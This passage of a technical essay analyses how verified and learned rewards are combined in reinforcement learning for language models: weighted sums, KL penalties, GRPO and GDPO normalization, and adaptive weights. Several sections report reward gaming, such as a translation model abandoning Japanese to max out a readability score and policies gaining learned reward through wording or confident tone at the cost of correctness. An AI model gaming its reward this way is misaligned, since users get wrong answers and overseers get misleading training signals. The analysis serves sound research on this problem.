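Suppose a policy with one parameter θ chooses A with probability σ(θ) and B otherwise. The average share of tests passed is then 0.2 + 0.8σ(θ), and the average learned score is 1 − 0.8σ(θ). Both are S-shaped curves in θ, neither convex nor concave, but plotted against each other they form a straight line. *SURF* makes the same observation about reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, where the problem is generally non-convex in the policy but strongly convex in the occupancy measure. The curvature in θ can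 still slow down or trap the training algorithm, but that is an optimization difficulty that would remain with any other way of combining the rewards.

The experiments in the dynamic-weighting paper don't demonstrate non-convexity either. They compare weights that change during training with three fixed settings, on rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity, and the changing weights often produce policies that dominate the fixed-weight ones. But the first theorem of the previous section shows that no policy can dominate one that truly maximizes a sum with positive weights, whatever the shape of the front. So if a fixed-weight policy is dominated, either its training had not reached the maximum or the test problems differed from the training problems in a way that mattered. The paper offers a more likely explanation, which is that some objectives are quicker to learn than others and fixed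 weights keep directing training toward those that have stopped improving.

### Averaging over prompts

A deterministic policy still gets most of the benefit, because training also averages over prompts. With 100 prompts, each with its own versions of A, B and C, the policy can write A on 50 and B on the other 50, which again gives averages of 0.6 and 0.6. Writing A on 51 and B on 49 gives 0.608 and 0.592.

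Some unsupported policies, such as one that writes C on a single prompt, can still be Pareto optimal. No Pareto-optimal policy writes C more than once, because replacing one C with A and another with B raises the total of each score over those two prompts from 1.1 to 1.2. A single C puts the average on each score only 0.0005 below the straight line.

A theorem by Lloyd Shapley and Jon Folkman about sums of sets generalizes this. It implies that if a randomized policy can reach a pair of averages, so can a policy that randomizes on at most two prompts, because there are two rewards, and gives a fixed response to each of the others. Using fixed responses on those two prompts too changes each average by at most 2/n, where n is the number of prompts and scores run from 0 to 1. With 1,000 prompts, the change is at most 0.002.

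This limits the effect of non-convexity in the knapsack-like problem of deciding where to fail tests. With many prompts, each unsupported combination lies close to the boundary that weighted sums can reach. The argument assumes that the policy can choose its response to each prompt separately.

### Almost every weight selects a corner

Training with a weight that makes a policy optimal won't necessarily find that policy. At a = 0.5, A, B and every mixture of them have the same weighted sum, so training could end with 10% A, 50% A or 90% A. At any other weight, the best policy always writes the same program.

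Lu and colleagues show that almost all weights select a corner of the polytope, where some deterministic policy is optimal. The mixed policies along an edge are optimal only under one exact set of weights. A developer rarely knows those weights in advance, and even a slight error in them selects a corner instead. Most reinforcement learning algorithms add to the problem by favoring deterministic policies. That preference is reasonable for a single reward, where at least one optimal policy is always deterministic.

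Qiu and colleagues see this lack of control as a reason to prefer the Chebyshev distance, applied to a policy's averages. Along the edge from A to B, the two shortfalls from the ideal point (1, 1) always add up to 0.8, and the best policy makes the weighted shortfalls equal. Equal weights give the half-and-half mixture. Doubling the weight on the tests gives a policy that writes A two thirds of the time, with averages of 0.73 and 0.47. Each choice of weights now gives one mixture, and a small change in the weights changes the mixture only slightly.

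### How a KL penalty removes the jumps

Lu and colleagues instead propose keeping the weighted sum and adding a strongly concave function of the policy, one that curves downward everywhere by at least a fixed amount. They use entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability. The KL penalty works the same way, and entropy is the special case where the reference model gives every response the same probability.

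The ties disappear because the penalty curves upward. If two different policies had the same best total, counting the penalty, their half-and-half mixture would have the average of their rewards but a penalty below the average of theirs, so it would beat both. Each choice of weights therefore has exactly one best policy. Lu and colleagues also prove that this policy's returns change continuously with the weights and that positive weights can reach every Pareto-optimal point of the modified problem.

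The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows how strong the effect is. If the reference model gives A, B and C a probability of one third each, the odds of A against B are

π(A) / π(B) = exp(1.6(a − 0.5) / β)

The table gives the resulting probability of A.

| Weight a | No penalty | β = 0.001 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 14% |
| 0.49 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 35% |
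| 0.50 | anything | 50% | 50% | 38% |
| 0.51 | 100% | 100% | 83% | 41% |
| 0.60 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 68% |

With β = 0.1, increasing a from 0.4 to 0.6 smoothly raises the average share of tests passed from 0.37 to 0.81. The rate of increase is still uneven, since moving a from 0 to 0.2 raises the share only from 0.20 to 0.22.

The penalty that provides this smoothness also lowers the scores. With a = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the policy still writes C 23% of the time and averages 0.588 on both scores, slightly below the 0.6 possible without the penalty. With β = 1, even a weight of 1 on the tests gives an average of only 0.69, because the policy has to stay close to the reference model. Lu and colleagues saw the same trade-off in simulated robots. Their method did better than earlier weighted-sum algorithms on four tasks. On the one task where they varied the regularization strength, stronger regularization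 made training faster and more stable, but the strongest setting lowered the final performance.

In language-model training, the KL penalty is often too weak to matter. At DeepSeek's β of 0.001, a developer who wanted the model to choose A between 17% and 83% of the time would have to set the weight a between 0.499 and 0.501. Yin and colleagues set β to zero, which removes the penalty. Stopping training early may preserve some of the reference model's randomness, but then the result no longer depends on the weight alone.

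The penalty also doesn't make the best policy write C most often unless the reference model already does. If the reference model wrote C 80% of the time and A and B 10% each, the best policy for a = 0.5 and β = 0.1 would still write C 71% of the time. With β = 0.01, that falls to 3%.

### What a real network can represent

The convexity proof assumes that the policy can use any probabilities. A neural network has a fixed number of parameters shared across all its tasks, so the set of average rewards it can reach may be smaller and non-convex.

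Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) analyzed this in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, using a linear network that learns several prediction tasks with a shared hidden layer and a separate output layer for each task. If the hidden layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, the network can fit every task as well as a linear model can, and the Pareto front is a single point. If it has fewer, the tasks compete for capacity. Hu and colleagues show that at the two extremes, one hidden unit or one fewer than the number of tasks, the attainable results form several curved surfaces that cross each other. A balanced solution can lie in the valley where surfaces meet, which cannot be reached by any weighting of the tasks.

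A network with three tasks and one hidden unit is enough to show the problem. It has one shared feature, so every prediction is a multiple of that feature. In this example, each task's ideal prediction is a vector of length 1, and the three vectors point slightly away from each other, with a cosine of −0.2 between any two. The network explains a share of each task equal to the squared cosine between that task's vector and the shared feature.

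The best balanced feature explains 36% of each task, and no other feature does at least as well on all three and better on at least one. But for any weights that add up to 1, some other feature has a weighted average of at least 40%, so the balanced one never has the highest average. With equal weights, one of the features with the highest average explains 60% of the first task, 60% of the second and none of the third.

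This is the same problem as with A, B and C, and randomization solves it too. Three networks win in this way, each ignoring a different task. A network chosen at random from the three for each use explains 40% of every task on average, compared with 36% for the balanced network. Hu and colleagues propose randomization for the same reason.

The result transfers only partly to language models. In Hu and colleagues' setting, the tasks conflict only because the network is too small, so a larger one removes the conflict. Correctness and learned reward can conflict in the responses themselves, so the front would not shrink to a point however large the model was. A language model can also easily mix two responses to one prompt by splitting its probability at the first token where they differ. Limited capacity is more likely to matter across prompts, when the best policy would treat two similar prompts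 differently but the network is too small to distinguish them. None of these papers measured how far a large language model's set of attainable averages is from convex, so it isn't safe to say that weighted sums provably fail or provably succeed in actual training.

### One user, one response

The most serious objection to weighted sums, whatever the shape of the front, is that a policy can score well on average without giving any user a useful program. Each user gets only one program, and under the A-and-B mixture, half of the users get working code that is hard to read, while the other half get tidy code that fails 16 of its 20 tests. If a program has to be both correct and readable to be useful, no user gets a useful one, even though the mixture's averages for correctness and readability are both better than C's.

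Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, distinguish two goals that are easy to confuse. Let W be a function that turns a pair of scores into one number. The scalarized expected return averages the scores first and then applies W to the averages. The expected scalarized return applies W to each outcome and then averages the results. If W is a weighted sum, the two are equal. If W is the product of the scores, they can rank policies differently:

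| Policy | Average scores | Product of the averages | Average of the products | Responses with both scores at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | (1.0, 0.2) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0% |
| Half A, half B | (0.6, 0.6) | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0% |
| Always C | (0.55, 0.55) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 100% |

The mixture is best if the developer multiplies the average scores, and C is best if the developer multiplies the scores of each response and then averages the products. For a concave W, the expected scalarized return, which applies W to each response before averaging, is never higher than W applied to the average scores, and the gap can be as wide as possible. Peng and colleagues point out that a policy can be optimal when W is applied to the averages but score zero when W is applied to each response, if it does well on one objective or the other but never on both in the same response.

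In the paper's example, a robot taxi has three time steps before it must recharge. It can serve three rides in neighborhood A, two in neighborhood B, or one in each. Maximizing a weighted sum never selects one ride in each, because the weight on B would have to be at least twice the weight on A and also no greater than it. A randomized policy that serves only A with 40% probability, and only B otherwise, averages 1.2 rides per neighborhood. That looks better than one each, but on any given day one of the neighborhoods has no taxi.

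The right goal depends on who bears the result. Peng and colleagues accept that averaging first makes sense for decisions the same agent repeats many times. A company that cares about its total computing bill can offset an expensive response with a cheap one, but a user who receives an unreadable program isn't helped when somebody else receives a readable but broken one. The same problem affects rules such as "at least 60% of tests passed on average", which a mixture can satisfy even when some of its responses don't.

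*Distributional Pareto-Optimal Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues) redefines the Pareto front to account for the whole distribution of outcomes. In its definition, one policy dominates another only if its average W is at least as high for every W that never falls when a score rises. This puts "always C" back on the front, although averaging had removed it. Let W be 1 if both scores are at least 0.55 and 0 otherwise. C then gets 1 every time, and any policy that sometimes writes A or B averages less than 1, so it can't dominate "always C".

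To fix the problem for single responses, the developer can compute W from each response's two scores and train on the result. The average of W is again linear in the policy's probabilities, so the convexity proof still holds, with one reward in place of two. With the product as the reward, a policy that maximizes the average reward always writes C. If the developer instead used the product of the batch averages, the best policy would again be the mixture.

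When rewards accumulate over several steps, the best action can depend on past rewards as well as on the current state. Suppose W is the product of two totals, and an agent can add either (1, 1) or (10, 0) to them. If both totals are zero, (1, 1) is better. If the agent has already earned (0, 10), then (10, 0) is better, since it gives a product of 100 instead of 11. Cai and colleagues handle this by adding the running totals to the state and, ignoring discounting, rewarding each step with the change in W. Ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms can then optimize W without modification.

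*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* makes the geometric objection and also objects that a weighted sum treats values as "mutually compensatory", so enough of one makes up for a lack of another. For a model that samples its responses, the second objection is stronger because it holds even if the set of attainable averages is convex, and no search over weights can fix the problem.

### The practical record of weighted sums

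In multi-task learning experiments, weighted sums have performed better than the theory might suggest. Specialized optimizers in that field compute a separate gradient for each task and combine the gradients in a way that limits conflicts between them. According to Hu and colleagues, Kurin and colleagues and Derrick Xin and colleagues both found in 2022 that a plain weighted sum matched or surpassed these optimizers, given suitable hyperparameters and regularization. Some of the optimizers' apparent advantage had come from comparing them with poorly tuned sums.

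Hu and colleagues wrote their analysis partly as a reply. They show theoretically that some balanced solutions cannot be reached with any weights, and in their experiments on real data the specialized optimizers showed potential for finding such solutions. The two sets of findings are compatible because a weighted sum can match the specialized optimizers on overall performance and still be unable to produce a particular compromise. Which finding matters more depends on whether the developer needs that compromise.

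Later papers have also found smaller differences than their theoretical sections suggest. *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025), which trains networks that edit other networks to meet requirements such as fairness, describes weighted sums' failure on inward-bending fronts as a fundamental limitation. It then compares a weighted sum with an algorithm that can reach any point on the front. When the task was to reduce bias in predictions from census data, the two methods produced "qualitatively similar" fronts. The other algorithm's main advantage was that it needed fewer preference settings to cover much of the front, but its guarantees held only for the training data.

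Nonlinear alternatives can also be hard to train. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaced the weighted sum inside PPO with a smooth approximation of the maximum over objectives. A mild version behaved almost like a weighted sum, a strong version made training unstable, and no setting in between worked across all the environments. One reason is that PPO's clipping range suits advantages that combine linearly. A nonlinear transformation enlarges some updates and shrinks others, so the same range is too loose in some directions and too tight in others. This failure concerns transformations inside the training objective, whereas computing a nonlinear reward for each response before training starts leaves the algorithm unchanged.

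*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) compared a range of scalarization methods for language models and found a persistent problem, cross-objective interference, in which training improves some objectives at the expense of others. Its own method, which adjusts the weights during training, reduced the interference. When the objectives were already improving together, the method did about as well as a fixed weighted sum.

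## What a weight does inside the training update

A weight sets a fixed exchange rate between two rewards. But GRPO trains on the advantage rather than the weighted sum itself, and computing the advantage involves dividing by the group's standard deviation, which changes how much each reward counts from one prompt to the next.

### The effective weight

Suppose a developer multiplies each reward R_k by a weight w_k and adds the results to get a total S. Subtracting the mean of a sum is the same as subtracting the mean of each part, so GRPO's advantage is

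A = (S − mean of S) / σ_S = Σ w_k·(R_k − mean of R_k) / σ_S

where σ_S is the standard deviation of the totals in the group. Let σ_k be the standard deviation of reward k in the same group, and let Z_k = (R_k − mean of R_k) / σ_k. Z_k is the standardized reward, which counts how many standard deviations a response lies above or below the group's mean. Replacing R_k − mean of R_k with σ_k·Z_k gives

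A = Σ (w_k·σ_k / σ_S)·Z_k

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, prove this result and call the term in parentheses the effective multiplier. It is the weight that the update actually gives to the standardized reward. It grows with the reward's spread in the group, and it also depends on every other reward, because

σ_S² = Σⱼ Σ_k wⱼ·w_k·Cov(Rⱼ, R_k)

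In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, both rewards have a standard deviation of 0.327, so the effective weights of 1.33 and 0.33 keep the 4-to-1 ratio that the developer chose. With a 0/1 checker, the two standard deviations are rarely equal. If a share q of the responses is correct, the checker's standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)), which is largest when half of them are correct and zero when all or none are. The table shows the effective weights for groups of 16 responses with a = 0.8, when the learned scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 and no correlation with correctness.

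| Correct responses | σ of v | Effective weight of v | Effective weight of p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 16 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| 1 of 16 | 0.24 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| 0 or 16 of 16 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

In the last row, the weight has no effect. The totals differ only through (1 − a)·p, and their standard deviation is (1 − a)·σ_p, so 1 − a cancels when the differences are divided by it. A developer could set a to 0.999 and get the same update from this group. As the policy improves, more of its groups are entirely correct, so the learned reward determines more of the training even though the weight stays the same.

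Dividing every response's total by the same number doesn't change the ranking within a group. For any two responses to one prompt, 0.1 of v still counts as much as 0.4 of p. But the division distorts how much the learned score matters from one prompt to another. A gap of 0.1 in learned score changes the advantage by 0.05 in the first row and by 1.00 in the last, so the same gap has 20 times the effect when every response in the group is correct as when half are.

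Changing the weight on one reward also changes the effective weights of the others. In the group with 8 correct responses, if both rewards have a weight of 1, the effective weights are 0.98 for correctness and 0.20 for the learned score. Doubling the weight on correctness changes them to 0.995 and 0.10, which barely strengthens correctness but halves the influence of the learned score. This is especially a problem for algorithms that adjust the weights during training, as Girgis and colleagues do to enforce constraints. They standardize each reward before applying the weights, which generally worked better in their experiments.

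Some developers leave out the division, as in the variant Dr. GRPO. A gap of 0.1 in learned score then changes the advantage by 0.02 on every prompt, so the weights keep the same meaning throughout the batch. But the reward with the larger spread still dominates. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) show in *MO-GRPO* that when uncorrelated rewards have equal weights, the correlation between reward k and the advantage approaches σ_k/σ_S in large groups. For two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. Dividing all the advantages by a constant doesn't affect a correlation, so Dr. GRPO has the same imbalance within a group.

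Ichihara and colleagues trained models to translate English into readable Japanese, using a learned measure of translation quality and a readability score as rewards. The readability score varied more. Under GRPO, one model learned to raise it by avoiding difficult Japanese words, and eventually stopped using Japanese characters at all. It answered in simple English instead, and one such answer had a readability score of 0.99.

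### Normalizing each reward separately

Ichihara and colleagues' solution, MO-GRPO, standardizes each reward within the group and then adds the results, so that A = Σ Z_k. If the K rewards are uncorrelated, each has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage, regardless of its spread. Changing a reward's units by multiplying it by a positive constant also has no effect, because its standard deviation is multiplied by the same constant. Yin and colleagues' division of the reward model's scores by 20 would therefore have made no difference under MO-GRPO.

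In the translation test, a separate language model compared each model's output before and after training. For the model that had drifted into English, the GRPO version beat the original in 35.6% of comparisons, the Dr. GRPO version in 42.6% and the MO-GRPO version in 68.8%. With MO-GRPO, the readability score rose only slightly, from 0.67 to 0.69, but translation quality no longer fell.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA arrived at the same normalization in *GDPO* (group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization), published at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. They started from a different problem, which is that GRPO can give quite different groups the same advantages.

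Suppose the policy writes two responses to a prompt, and two checkers each score each response 0 or 1. In one group, the better response satisfies one checker and the totals are 0 and 1. In another, it satisfies both and the totals are 0 and 2. GRPO assigns advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 in both cases. (Liu and colleagues compute the standard deviation with n − 1 in the denominator. Dividing by n would give −1 and +1.) Of the six possible pairs of totals, the three with unequal totals all produce these same advantages, and the three with equal totals produce zeros.

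GDPO calculates the advantages in three steps:

1. Standardize each reward within the group, giving Z_k for every response.
2. Multiply by the weights and add, giving Σ w_k·Z_k.
3. Subtract the mean of these sums over the whole batch of prompts and divide by their standard deviation.

Before the third step, when one response satisfies neither checker, the other now gets +1.41 if it satisfies both and +0.71 if it satisfies only one. The third step keeps the advantages from growing as developers add rewards. It preserves the difference between the two groups because it divides the whole batch by one number. When Liu and colleagues left out this step, some training runs failed to converge.

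GDPO also stops the weight from cancelling when every response in a group is correct. The checker then contributes nothing, and a learned score with weight 0.2 contributes 0.2·Z_p. Lowering the weight therefore still weakens the learned score's effect, which is not true of GRPO.

As evidence that GDPO gives a more precise signal, Liu and colleagues count how many distinct patterns of advantages each method can produce. GDPO produces many more than GRPO, and leaving out GRPO's division adds only a few. But more patterns aren't necessarily better, since a method could also create new ones by ranking responses badly. One of their examples is also mistaken. They state that GDPO would produce nonzero advantages for three responses scored (1, 1, 0) by one checker and (0, 0, 1) by the other, although the totals are all equal. The standardized scores are exact opposites, so with equal weights they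 add up to zero under GDPO as well.

### GDPO on tools, mathematics and code

The experiments are better evidence. In the first, Liu and colleagues trained two small Qwen models to call software tools, with a correctness reward from −3 to 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. Averaged over five runs, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 32.8% on a standard tool-use benchmark with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and it formatted 80.7% of its answers correctly with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. The 3-billion-parameter model's gains from GDPO were smaller, 1.7 points in accuracy and 0.6 points in correct formatting.

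GRPO without the division reached 29.3% accuracy on the smaller model, but 0% of its answers were correctly formatted. Liu and colleagues attribute this to instability. Another possible reason is that format had too little effective weight. When all the responses in a group are equally correct, GRPO's division enlarges any difference in format to full size. Without the division, that difference stays small compared with the correctness differences in other groups.

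The correctness reward had six times the range of the format reward, so standardizing them separately changed their balance as well as how they were combined. This weakens the comparison, because a GRPO run with a larger weight on format might have closed some of the gap. Liu and colleagues don't report such a run.

The mathematics experiment avoids this problem by using two 0/1 rewards, one for a correct answer and one for a response of at most 4,000 tokens. The table shows results on the 2024 AIME, a 30-problem competition. Each cell gives the accuracy, then the share of responses over the length limit.

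| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% / 91.5% | 23.1% / 10.8% | 29.4% / 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% / 85.6% | 50.2% / 2.1% | 53.1% / 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% / 71.3% | 54.6% / 2.5% | 56.9% / 0.1% |

GDPO was better on both measures for all three models, although a gap of 3 points on AIME corresponds to only about one problem. On four other mathematics benchmarks, it was more accurate for the smallest model. For the two larger models, the methods were within a point of each other, and each was sometimes ahead. GDPO produced fewer overlong responses throughout. Both methods made all three models less accurate on AIME than before training, so better normalization reduced the accuracy lost to the length reward but didn't eliminate the loss.

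For code, Liu and colleagues rewarded the share of tests passed and, for programs that passed every test, a short response. GDPO's pass rate was between 1.1 and 3.3 points higher than GRPO's on four benchmarks. When they added a third reward for code that runs without errors, the pass rates became nearly equal, but GDPO produced fewer overlong responses and fewer programs that crashed or failed to compile.

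Other researchers have started to adopt the method. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026), for example, uses it to train a search agent. But Liu and colleagues tested it only with rewards that came from a rule or a program, so their experiments don't show what happens when one of the standardized rewards is a reward model's score.

### Making one reward depend on another

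In the mathematics runs, the policy learned to write short responses within about 100 steps, and its accuracy fell at first. Liu and colleagues tested the effect of lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 on the 7-billion-parameter model, with the weight on correctness fixed at 1. Lowering the length weight to 0.5 hardly changed how often responses to AIME problems exceeded the length limit. The policy clearly started to write more long responses only at 0.25.

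Cancellation partly explains why GRPO was insensitive to the weight. If all 16 responses to a hard problem are wrong, their totals differ only in length, and the length reward controls the update whatever its weight. But cancellation can't be the whole explanation, because GDPO was almost as insensitive. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that a policy will optimize the easier reward unless the weights differ enough to offset the difference in difficulty.

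They had more success with a conditioned reward, which counts only if another reward reaches a threshold t:

conditioned R_k = R_k if R_l ≥ t, and 0 otherwise

Here a response got the length reward only if its answer was also correct. With equal weights, a short correct response gets 2, a long correct one gets 1, and every wrong one gets 0, so a group of only wrong answers no longer trains the policy on length.

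With the conditioned reward, GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the model's original 55.4%. The share of overlong responses also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%, so some of the gain came from letting the policy reason for longer. GRPO's accuracy rose less, from 50.2% to 53.3%, while its share of overlong responses rose from 2.1% to 29.2%. The weight also became easier to use, because lowering it from 1 to 0.25 now steadily increased the share of long responses.

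If a learned reward can be negative, a developer who wants to condition it in this way first has to shift the scores so that they are all positive. Otherwise, a correct response with a score of −1 would get a lower learned reward than wrong responses, whose scores are replaced with 0.

### When a tiny preference outweighs a correct answer

Separate normalization also has a drawback, which is that it gives every reward the same spread in every group, even if the original differences were too small to mean anything. Suppose a group has four responses, only the first is correct, and the reward model gives all four nearly identical scores. Both rewards have a weight of 1.

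| Response | v | p | Raw sum | GRPO advantage | Z_v | Z_p | Z_v + Z_p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.50 | +1.73 | +1.73 | −1.41 | +0.32 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.54 | −0.55 | −0.58 | +1.41 | +0.84 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.52 | 0.52 | −0.59 | −0.58 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.52 | 0.52 | −0.59 | −0.58 | 0 | −0.58 |

With the raw sum, the correct response scores far above the others and is the only one GRPO reinforces. After separate normalization, the wrong response with the highest learned score gets 0.84 and the correct one gets only 0.32. The learned scores have a standard deviation of 0.014, so normalization turns the 0.04 gap between these two responses into 2.83, while the verified reward's gap between a correct and a wrong answer becomes 2.31. GDPO's third step can't fix this because it doesn't change the ranking within a group.

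Normalizing each reward separately makes the rewards' influence relative to each other vary with the prompt. One unit of reward k counts for w_k/σ_k, so a unit counts for more when the reward varies less. In a group of 16 where half the answers are correct, the difference between right and wrong is 2 standard deviations. If 15 of the 16 also follow the required format, the difference between following and breaking it is 4.1. With equal weights, a formatting error then lowers the total about twice as much as a wrong answer, although each lowered it by 1 point before normalization.

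A larger weight on correctness prevents the inversion, and the developer can calculate how large it has to be. In a group of n responses, two standardized scores can differ by at most √(2n), which happens when all the other responses are exactly at the mean. For a 0/1 checker, the standardized gap between right and wrong is 1/√(q(1 − q)), which is never less than 2. A correct response therefore always ranks above a wrong one if

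w_v / w_p > √(2n) / 2 = √(n/2)

The ratio has to exceed 1.41 for groups of 4 and 2.83 for groups of 16, which corresponds to an a of about 0.74. This guarantee holds for any reward model, whatever the scale of its scores. A raw sum has no such guarantee unless the developer knows the largest possible gap in learned scores.

Noise can affect the update even when the ratio is safe. If the reward model can't reliably distinguish a response that scores 0.50 from one that scores 0.54, separate normalization makes its errors as large as a clear preference. GRPO does the same when all the responses in a group are correct, but separate normalization does it in every group.

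### How adding rewards reduces their variance

In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) object to adding rewards for a different reason. They argue that a sum varies less than its parts and so gives a weaker signal. They used HealthBench, a set of health questions with expert-written criteria for the answers. Their method sorts the criteria into five categories: accuracy, completeness, instruction following, context awareness and communication quality. The usual reward is a weighted average of all five.

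Their theorem assumes that all the category scores have the same variance σ² and that the correlation between any two is below some ρ, which is less than 1. If the weights β_m add up to 1, the variance of the average is

Var(R) = σ²·(Σ β_m² + 2 Σ βᵢ·βⱼ·ρᵢⱼ)

with the second sum running over all pairs of categories. Because the weights add up to 1, the terms 2βᵢβⱼ add up to 1 − Σ β_m². Replacing every correlation with the larger number ρ gives

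Var(R) < σ²·(ρ + (1 − ρ)·Σ β_m²) < σ²

With five equal weights and ρ = 0.3, for example, the average has less than 44% of the variance of a single category. Lan and colleagues checked this by sampling 16 real responses for each prompt. The average variance within a group was 0.10 for the combined score and between 0.16 and 0.20 for the separate categories.

The equal-variance assumption matters because, without it, the average can have a higher variance than one of the two scores. Suppose the checker's score v has a standard deviation of 0.5, the learned score p has one of 0.1, and the two are uncorrelated. Their average then has a variance of 0.065, which is below v's 0.25 but well above p's 0.01.

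To avoid the loss of variance, Lan and colleagues trained on one category at a time, switching to the next after each pass through the data. Final scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose for all four model sizes, from 0.556 to 0.576 for the smallest and from 0.762 to 0.788 for the largest. Each training step also took about half as long, because the judge had fewer criteria to read.

Variance probably doesn't explain these gains. Lan and colleagues trained mainly with GRPO, which divides rewards by their group's standard deviation, so rewards with variances of 0.10 and 0.20 both end up with a variance of 1. The smaller variance could still matter if the judge's errors didn't shrink with it, but averaging tends to reduce independent errors too.

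The order of the categories seems to have mattered at least as much. For the 4-billion-parameter model, random orders gave an average score of 0.712, and searching for a good order raised it to 0.746. The method also doesn't protect correctness while the policy is training on another category, so a well-written wrong answer can get full marks during a pass on communication quality.

### Weights that change during training

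If no fixed weight has a stable effect, an algorithm could adjust the weights as it goes. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* proposes two ways to do this. The more ambitious one computes a separate gradient ∇Jᵢ for each objective, showing how the policy's parameters would have to change to raise that objective's average reward. It then gives each objective an influence score and updates its weight:

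Iᵢ = ∇Jᵢ · Σ_k ∇J_k

wᵢ ← wᵢ·exp(η·Iᵢ / μ)

An objective gains weight if its gradient is large and points in the same direction as the other objectives' gradients. The learning rate η and the regularization factor μ control how fast the weights change. Finally, the algorithm divides the weights by their total so that they add up to 1.

With two rewards, the rule simplifies in an instructive way. Multiplying out the influence scores gives

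I_v = |∇J_v|² + ∇J_v·∇J_p  I_p = |∇J_p|² + ∇J_v·∇J_p

Both scores contain the same last term, which measures whether the rewards conflict. Only the difference between the scores affects the ratio of the weights, so this term cancels and weight always moves toward the reward with the larger gradient. If the policy already answers most prompts correctly, the checker's gradient will usually be small and the learned reward will gain weight, even if it is pushing the policy toward wrong answers. If the rewards are not normalized, changing the units of the learned reward also changes how the weights change.

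The comparison with fixed weights described earlier used a mathematics benchmark and simple rules to reward accuracy, conciseness and clarity. The clarity rule checked for words such as "first" and "second". The weight on conciseness soon fell to about 0.2, and most of that reduction was added to the weight on accuracy. With GRPO, the best checkpoints trained with changing weights averaged 83.6% accuracy and 650 tokens, compared with 83.0% to 83.6% and 831 to 861 tokens for the three sets of fixed weights. The responses were over 20% shorter at about the same accuracy.

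The second method keeps the developer's weights but multiplies the total reward by a bonus factor between 0.5 and 2. The factor is larger when the latest version of the policy has extended the Pareto front on a validation set. In the published algorithm, the same factor multiplies every reward in the batch before GRPO computes the advantages, so GRPO's division cancels the factor, just as it cancels the weight when all responses are correct.

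The method should therefore make no difference under GRPO. But the reported averages differ from the fixed-weight runs by up to 1.8 points of accuracy and about 80 tokens, which probably shows how much results vary by chance. The 180-token improvement from the gradient-based rule is well above this variation, but most of the accuracy differences are not.

Neither method lets a developer state that correctness comes first or that at least 95% of answers must be correct. The gradient-based rule is derived to choose weights that improve the unweighted sum of all the objectives at the next step. A developer can express priorities only through the starting weights, which the researchers set equal. They report limited gains for two models whose accuracy fell whenever their responses became shorter, and they leave to future work the question of which objective should take priority in such a conflict.

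Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JudgePanel*, come closer to stating priorities by giving each reward a target score. Every few steps, their algorithm compares a reward's recent average with its target. It raises the weight if the average is below the target and lowers it more cautiously if the average is above. They used this method to train a model that judges other models' answers, with four rewards covering the correctness of the verdict, its format and the quality of the reasoning. The table shows the judge's accuracy on two benchmarks.

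| Method | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, fixed weights | 87.5% | 84.0% |
| GRPO, adaptive weights | 90.0% | 85.6% |
| GDPO, fixed weights | 89.7% | 85.0% |
| GDPO, adaptive weights | 91.3% | 87.5% |

Adaptive weights helped with both algorithms, and on their own they helped slightly more than separate normalization did. But Qian and colleagues limit each weight to a fixed range, so a reward can stay below its target even after its weight reaches the maximum.

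## How a model trades correctness for learned reward

A weighted sum puts a price on correctness. Suppose a change in the policy's behavior lowers the verified reward by Δv and raises the learned reward by Δp. The sum rises if (1 − a)·Δp is larger than a·Δv, or equivalently if

Δp > a·Δv / (1 − a)

With a = 0.8, the sum rises if the policy gets one fewer answer right in every 20 but gains more than 0.2 in average learned score. This is true whether the gain comes from clearer explanations, a more confident tone or a flaw in the reward model.

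### Easy points come first

Suppose a policy can raise its learned score by 0.3 if it skips its final check of each answer and states the result with more confidence, but this lowers its chance of a correct answer by 5 percentage points. With a weight of a = 0.8 on the verified reward and 0.2 on the learned reward, the weighted sum rises on average by 0.2 × 0.3 − 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.02. Solving a hard problem that the policy now gets right once in 1,000 attempts would add 0.8, or 40 times as much.

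Training still favors the smaller gain at first, because the algorithm can only reinforce responses it samples. One small update changes the probability q of a behavior by about η·q(1 − q)·gain, where η is the step size. If half of the responses already skip the check, the probability of skipping it grows by 0.005η per update. The probability of solving the hard problem grows by 0.0008η, about a sixth as much. GRPO's division by the standard deviation increases the advantage of a rare correct response, but with groups of 16, only 1.6% of groups would contain one.

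A model can trade correctness for learned reward even when the reward model is accurate on average, because training amplifies whichever errors earn the most reward. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy trained with GRPO on a process reward model, which scores individual steps of reasoning. When researchers rephrased the policy's responses, 43% of its gain in reward disappeared, so much of the gain had come from wording.

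### Why no fixed weight is always safe

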